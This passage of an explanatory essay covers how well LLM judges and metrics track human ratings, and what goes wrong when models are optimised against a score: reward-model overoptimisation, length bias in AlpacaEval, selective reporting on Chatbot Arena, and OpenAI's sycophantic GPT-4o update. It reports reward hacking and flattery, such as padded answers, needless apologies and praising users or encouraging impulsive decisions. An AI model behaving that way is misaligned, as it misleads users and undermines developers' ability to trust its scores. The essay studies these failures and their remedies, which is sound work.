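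Disagreement among experts can also change which automated judge looks best. On the summaries whose relevance the *SummEval* experts disagreed about most, Mistral Large had the highest rank correlation with the experts' median rating (0.42, compared with 0.36 for Claude 3 Sonnet). When Elangovan and colleagues used a single expert as the reference, Sonnet came first with 0.22 and Mistral had 0.19. With only about 300 summaries, the second gap could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that we can't tell from these summaries which judge is better.

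### More than one defensible rating

Sometimes even a single rater would accept more than one answer. A sarcastic reply might reasonably count as toxic or not toxic, depending on how the rater reads the instructions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most rating forms allow only one answer, so the rater has to pick. A person and an LLM judge that would both accept either answer may still pick differently, which makes them look further apart than they are.

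Forcing raters to choose one answer also loses information that later analysis cannot recover. Suppose raters mark 30% of a chatbot's replies as toxic and 70% as not toxic. If everyone who chose "not toxic" would have rejected "toxic", then "toxic" was an acceptable answer 30% of the time. If 30% of the "not toxic" ratings came from people who would also have accepted "toxic", it was acceptable 51% of the time (30% + 0.3 × 70%). The recorded ratings are the same in both cases, but a developer who wants to filter out anything a reasonable person might call toxic needs to know which case applies.

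Guerdan and colleagues tested commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They chose a judge by its agreement with people's forced choices, then checked how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property was. It performed up to 31% worse than a judge chosen by comparing all the answers that people and the model would each accept. In one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on a standard measure of agreement for rating the fluency of summaries, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

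These figures indicate the possible error more than the typical error. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer. They tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. The usual method works better if people resolve doubtful cases much as the judge does.

The simplest remedy is to tell raters how to handle doubtful cases, for example by giving them a defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Alternatively, the developer can ask raters to mark every answer they consider acceptable, which takes more effort. The developer may not need these extra ratings for every item. In the simulations, 100 items rated both ways were enough to correct the remaining forced choices almost as well as complete information would have.

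### Differences between groups of users

Clearer instructions can't remove a difference in what people want or find offensive. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compares several language models with annotators from different groups. When rating offensiveness, the models were more likely to agree with white annotators and less likely to agree with college-educated ones. When rating politeness, they were more likely to agree with both groups, though some of these differences weren't statistically significant. Since the effect of education reversed between the two tasks, a developer couldn't correct for it by adjusting every score in the same way.

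People may differ less in their preferences between whole models. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compares how people of different ages chose between language models' marketing ideas. Every age group from 25 to 64 ranked the models in broadly the same order. Among people aged 25 to 54, about two-thirds of the models' strength scores were within 0.15 of the average. On the usual version of this scale, a model at the top of that range would beat one at the bottom only 57% of the time. The youngest and oldest groups seemed to differ more, but each contributed fewer than 200 comparisons, too few to tell a real difference from chance.

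When groups do differ, the make-up of the panel can decide the result. Suppose 55% of younger users prefer chatbot A to chatbot B, but only 20% of older users do. If older users make up a tenth of the panel, A gets 51.5% of the votes. If they make up a fifth, A gets 48% and loses to B, even though the chatbots are the same and no rater has made a mistake.

Finding such differences takes a large panel. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), researchers recruited 23,404 people from 22 groups in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models. The groups were defined by location, age, ethnicity and politics.

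### What a developer can do about it

The easiest response is for a developer to report who the raters were, what instructions they had and whether they saw one another's scores, alongside the judge's agreement with them. Narayanan also recommends checking that the panel's ratings distinguish the things the benchmark compares, which needs no new data if the separate ratings still exist. But disclosure doesn't change the score. A hospital that learns that a medical chatbot's score reflects doctors' ratings still doesn't know how well patients understand the answers. A description may also leave out an important detail. If it said only "three experts", a reader wouldn't know that the experts had revised their scores after seeing one another's.

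Another option is to fit a separate score for each group. This would show when a chatbot does well with one group and badly with another, which an average can hide. But if each score needs 200 ratings, as Subasic and colleagues' results suggest for a uniform task, 22 groups need 4,400. People within a group also disagree, so a score for women over 55 may suit many of them poorly. And developers who can release only one version must still decide how much each group's score should count, which is a question of fairness that they can't settle with ratings.

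Asking an LLM judge to answer as a member of each group would be much cheaper. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) finds that this has little effect on average, but only because it moves judges closer to some groups' ratings and further from others', especially those of minority groups. Separate scores produced this way could therefore be least accurate for the people they are supposed to represent, and a developer would need ratings from each group to check.

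A metric could instead predict the spread of ratings, such as 60% of people giving an answer 4 or 5 and 25% giving it 1. To test such predictions, Elangovan and colleagues group outputs by their median human rating and compare all the human ratings in each group with all the judge's. They found that Mistral Large, as the judge, almost never gave a summary 5 for coherence, although the median human rating was 5 for 24% of the summaries. A correlation could miss this fault. Errors on individual outputs can still go unnoticed with their method, because they can cancel out within a group. Checking the spread for a single output requires many people to rate it, but most datasets have between one and five ratings per output.

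The spread also doesn't show why raters disagree. If half the ratings of an answer are 1 and half are 5, there may be two groups with firm and opposite views, or the raters may be guessing and would answer differently tomorrow. The developer might offer two versions of the answer in the first case and rewrite the raters' instructions in the second. Only repeated ratings from the same people would show which case it is.

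## When systems are designed or trained to the score

Developers measure a metric's agreement with people on existing outputs. If they then use the metric to choose or train new systems, the outputs change and the correlation may no longer hold. The fifth assumption behind an order-weighted score is that makers do not design amplifiers to improve that score. AI developers routinely break the equivalent assumption, because they often train a model by changing it until a score goes up.

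### A high correlation that doesn't last

Suppose a chatbot's answers vary in accuracy and length, each on a scale of 0 to 10. People care only about accuracy, but the metric is 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × length.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Accuracy | Length | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49% | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Hasty | 49% | 6 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Padded | 2% | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |

The metric has a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy, which would satisfy most developers. Padded answers score highest even though they are the least accurate, but they are too rare to affect the correlation much.

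Now suppose the developer generates several answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n sampling.

| Answers generated per question | Average metric | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | 7.43 |
| 4 | 6.09 | 8.44 |
| 16 | 6.26 | 7.62 |
| 64 | 6.35 | 5.37 |
| 256 | 6.40 | 4.03 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers mostly eliminates the hasty ones, and accuracy improves. With 64, there is a 73% chance that at least one answer is padded, and a padded answer scores highest. Almost every answer the developer keeps is then careful or padded, and among those a higher score means lower accuracy, so the correlation falls from 0.88 to −1. The example, which illustrates overoptimisation, adapts one in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), with invented figures for length.

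### Amplifiers built for low THD

In 1934 Harold Black described negative feedback, a powerful way to lower THD in which an amplifier subtracts part of its output from its input so that its errors partly cancel. Designers adopted it almost universally, according to Cheever's 2001 master's thesis, *A New Methodology for Audio Frequency Power Amplifier Testing*. It let them use cheaper, more powerful but less linear components and still advertise low THD. By the mid-1990s, according to Hegglun, a THD of 0.003% was common for transistor amplifiers.

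Cheever argues that feedback lowers the total while adding the high-order harmonics that listeners mind most. Take a device whose only fault is a squared term, so that it produces only a second harmonic. Feedback returns some of that harmonic to the input, where it mixes with the fundamental and produces a third. The third returns in turn and produces a fourth and a fifth. Let h be the second harmonic without feedback, and F the factor by which feedback reduces the gain. For a constant output level, Cheever's formulas become approximately:

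second = h/F

third = 2h²(F − 1)/F²

fourth = 5h³(F − 1)²/F³

The next table gives calculated values for a device with 10% second harmonic.

| F | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | THD | Weighted by n²/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no feedback) | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.50% | 0.063% | 0.009% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.18% | 0.041% | 0.010% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.020% | 0.005% | 0.001% | 0.10% | 0.11% |

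Cheever is right that a little feedback creates harmonics that weren't there before. But his own formulas support the engineering reply that ample feedback lowers every order. The nth harmonic is strongest when F is n − 1, and with much more feedback it falls almost in proportion. Cheever doubts that practical amplifiers can use enough feedback to reduce very high orders, because too much makes them unstable. His doubt hardly matters for this device, since the ninth harmonic never exceeds 0.0001%. It matters more for an output stage with crossover distortion, which produces strong high-order harmonics even without feedback.

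Cheever also ran a listening test in which five people compared a 1.5-watt valve amplifier without feedback, which he had designed, with the Hafler DH500, a well-respected transistor amplifier that uses feedback. The valve amplifier had a THD of 1.36% and the Hafler less than 0.01%. The listeners didn't know which amplifier was playing, and all five preferred the valve amplifier every time. But Cheever attended every session and knew what he hoped to find, and he doesn't present a detailed analysis. The amplifiers also differed in much more than feedback, so the test provides evidence against relying on THD but little evidence about the effect of feedback.

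His own metric compares each harmonic with the one that the ear generates at the same loudness. It scored the valve amplifier at 365 and a transistor amplifier at 7,540 (lower is better), although their THD was similar. However, the transistor amplifier was a 10-watt model of marginal quality, not the Hafler, so the scores can't be checked against the blind test.

### Would a weighted figure have helped?

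Hegglun believes that if engineers had adopted a weighted figure when transistor amplifiers appeared, they would have dealt with crossover distortion much sooner. This is plausible, because order-squared weighting penalises crossover distortion heavily. But the weighting wouldn't have discouraged feedback in general. In the table above, adding feedback lowers the weighted figure almost as fast as it lowers THD, so a designer working to either would have added as much feedback as possible.

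A new figure would also have given makers new ways to score well without making their amplifiers sound better. Cheever describes how the audio engineer Norman Crowhurst showed in 1959 that a tester could make intermodulation distortion seem to vanish by choosing test frequencies at which it cancelled. Cheever also attributes the harsh sound of early transistor amplifiers to circuits that were too slow for the feedback they used. Sudden changes in the music exposed this fault, which ordinary steady-tone tests could miss. In 1978 Matti Otala compared five kinds of test on five distortion mechanisms and found that none detected all five well.

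A weighted figure would therefore probably have removed the incentive to neglect crossover distortion and moved some effort towards other faults the test didn't cover. That would still have been an improvement if the remaining faults were less audible, but nobody can test this now.

### Training on a reward model

Much of the training of chatbots uses a score directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers proceed as follows:

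1. The chatbot writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. It is usually a language model altered to give each answer a number, r. The predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), so a lead of one point means 73%.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

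Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the chatbot moves away from its original behaviour. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they divide the new chatbot's probability of giving an answer by the original chatbot's, take the logarithm, and average over the answers the new chatbot gives.

RLHF can bring large gains. In a 2022 experiment cited in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the weak point is that the reward model learns from one set of answers and then has to score another. Training may lead the chatbot to styles that were rare in the original comparisons.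 *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to score apologies highly. A chatbot trained on it could raise its score by apologising unnecessarily.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold model's score.

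The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the score improves at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy, and larger proxies gave better results. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data for n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held for n up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

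Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then really 1 point better on average, and one that scores 4 points above is 2 points better. Quality rises half as much as the score, so more optimisation still helps. Quality falls only if the errors are worst where the scores are highest, as they are for the padded answers.

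Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much human data a given amount of optimisation needs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, and found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this law, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. A plain logarithm, under which it would take a million, fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact number is uncertain. Under either law, collecting more comparisons of the same kind soon brings little benefit.

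The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation also occurs when developers train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and that this can happen before the model has seen all the data once.

### Length and the AlpacaEval correction

AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark from 2023, had a bias towards detailed answers that developers could exploit by adding one sentence to a model's prompt. An LLM judge compared the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model itself to be concise or to "answer with as much detail as possible". Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed.

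To correct this, they fitted a regression to the judge's choices:

chance of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function converts any number into a probability. The model term represents general quality, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when the difference is large. Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero to estimate what the judge would have chosen if the answers had been equally long. For example, if a model is as good as the baseline but its extra length adds 0.6, its win rate is 65% before the correction and 50% after.

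The correction narrowed the baseline's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this increase could be chance (p = 0.07). But a developer could now cheat by cutting answers short wherever the model did badly, because the regression would attribute the low scores to length. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of the length term to prevent this.

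The correction also works only for a bias that someone has identified, and the bias can go in the opposite direction, as it did with the six judges that Maia Polo and colleagues tested. AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncorrected because people in their data showed a similar preference for longer answers, but later systems exploited the judge's preference further than people would probably have tolerated.

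### Tuning for Chatbot Arena

Developers can still tune to the score when human voters replace the automated judge. Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before its Llama 4 release.

Choosing the best of several noisy ratings inflates the result even when the versions are identical. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points or more, so chance could also explain much of the second gap.

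Singh and colleagues also trained a small model on three data mixtures, with 0%, 30% and 70% from the Arena. Its win rates on ArenaHard, a set of difficult Arena prompts where an LLM judges the answers, were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% respectively. Its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. They regard this as overfitting, but the model may have become better at the open-ended questions that Arena users ask, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't detect. The results show that the gains didn't carry over to MMLU, but they don't show that the answers became worse. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

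*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and suggests that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. The Arena experiments don't test this, because they concern selection and access to data. To test it, researchers would need to know whether the answers users preferred were better for them.

### When the raters are won over

A score can rise while the outputs get worse, for two reasons. The metric may stop matching the raters' judgement, so that people would dislike the new outputs if they saw them. Or the raters themselves may be swayed by style or flattery, and like outputs that serve them worse. In the second case, training pushes the system towards answers that increase the error the raters share.

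The best-known case of flattery is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model praised users excessively, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

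OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. This is the company's own account, which gives no figures and describes several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

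Better calibration can address only the first failure. If a reward model favours needless apologies that people dislike, new ratings will reveal the mistake and developers can correct it. But when people enjoy flattery, even a perfectly calibrated metric will predict high ratings for flattering answers, and training on it will produce more of them.

### How well the remedies work

Collecting fresh ratings on the new outputs has the best experimental support. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle four times. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 prompts, using answers from the latest chatbot, and retrained the reward model. After one round, heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below its starting level, but after four rounds the score stayed above that level if each round's training restarted from the original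 chatbot. Chatbots that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover.

Keeping the ratings from every round worked best, but using only the latest 1,000 also helped a good deal, so the benefit came partly from rating new outputs, not just from having more data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The models were small, and another model supplied the ratings in place of people, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots. New ratings also can't correct flattery if the new raters enjoy it as much as the old ones did.

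Developers can also check a system with a metric they didn't use in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends held-out human judgements, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. Such checks can detect a problem but don't prevent it, and they work only if their blind spots differ from those of the training score. In the main experiments by Wolf and colleagues, averaging the reward models from all rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one, perhaps because the reward models shared blind spots. Combining them worked better when the models were larger. A held-out test also loses its value as developers learn what is in it. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the Arena prompts they received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

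The best-of-n curve suggests that limiting optimisation sacrifices little quality. Stopping at half the ideal value of d still gives three-quarters of the maximum gain. If quality peaks when the developer picks the best of 1,100 answers, picking the best of 11 would achieve this. The peak is hard to locate because the proxy score keeps rising past it. The theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests, as a rough guide, that n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, but developers still need ratings of the optimised outputs to set the exact limit. The usual KL penalty is no substitute for these ratings, because Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

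Only checking outcomes can reveal that a system has won over its raters. A developer might test whether students who used a tutoring chatbot can later solve problems without it, whatever they thought of its explanations. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block launches over it even when user tests look good. It hasn't reported how much these measures reduce flattery. The choice of outcome also matters. OpenAI's user tests already included usage patterns, but people may well use a flattering chatbot more, so heavier use isn't evidence that it serves them better.
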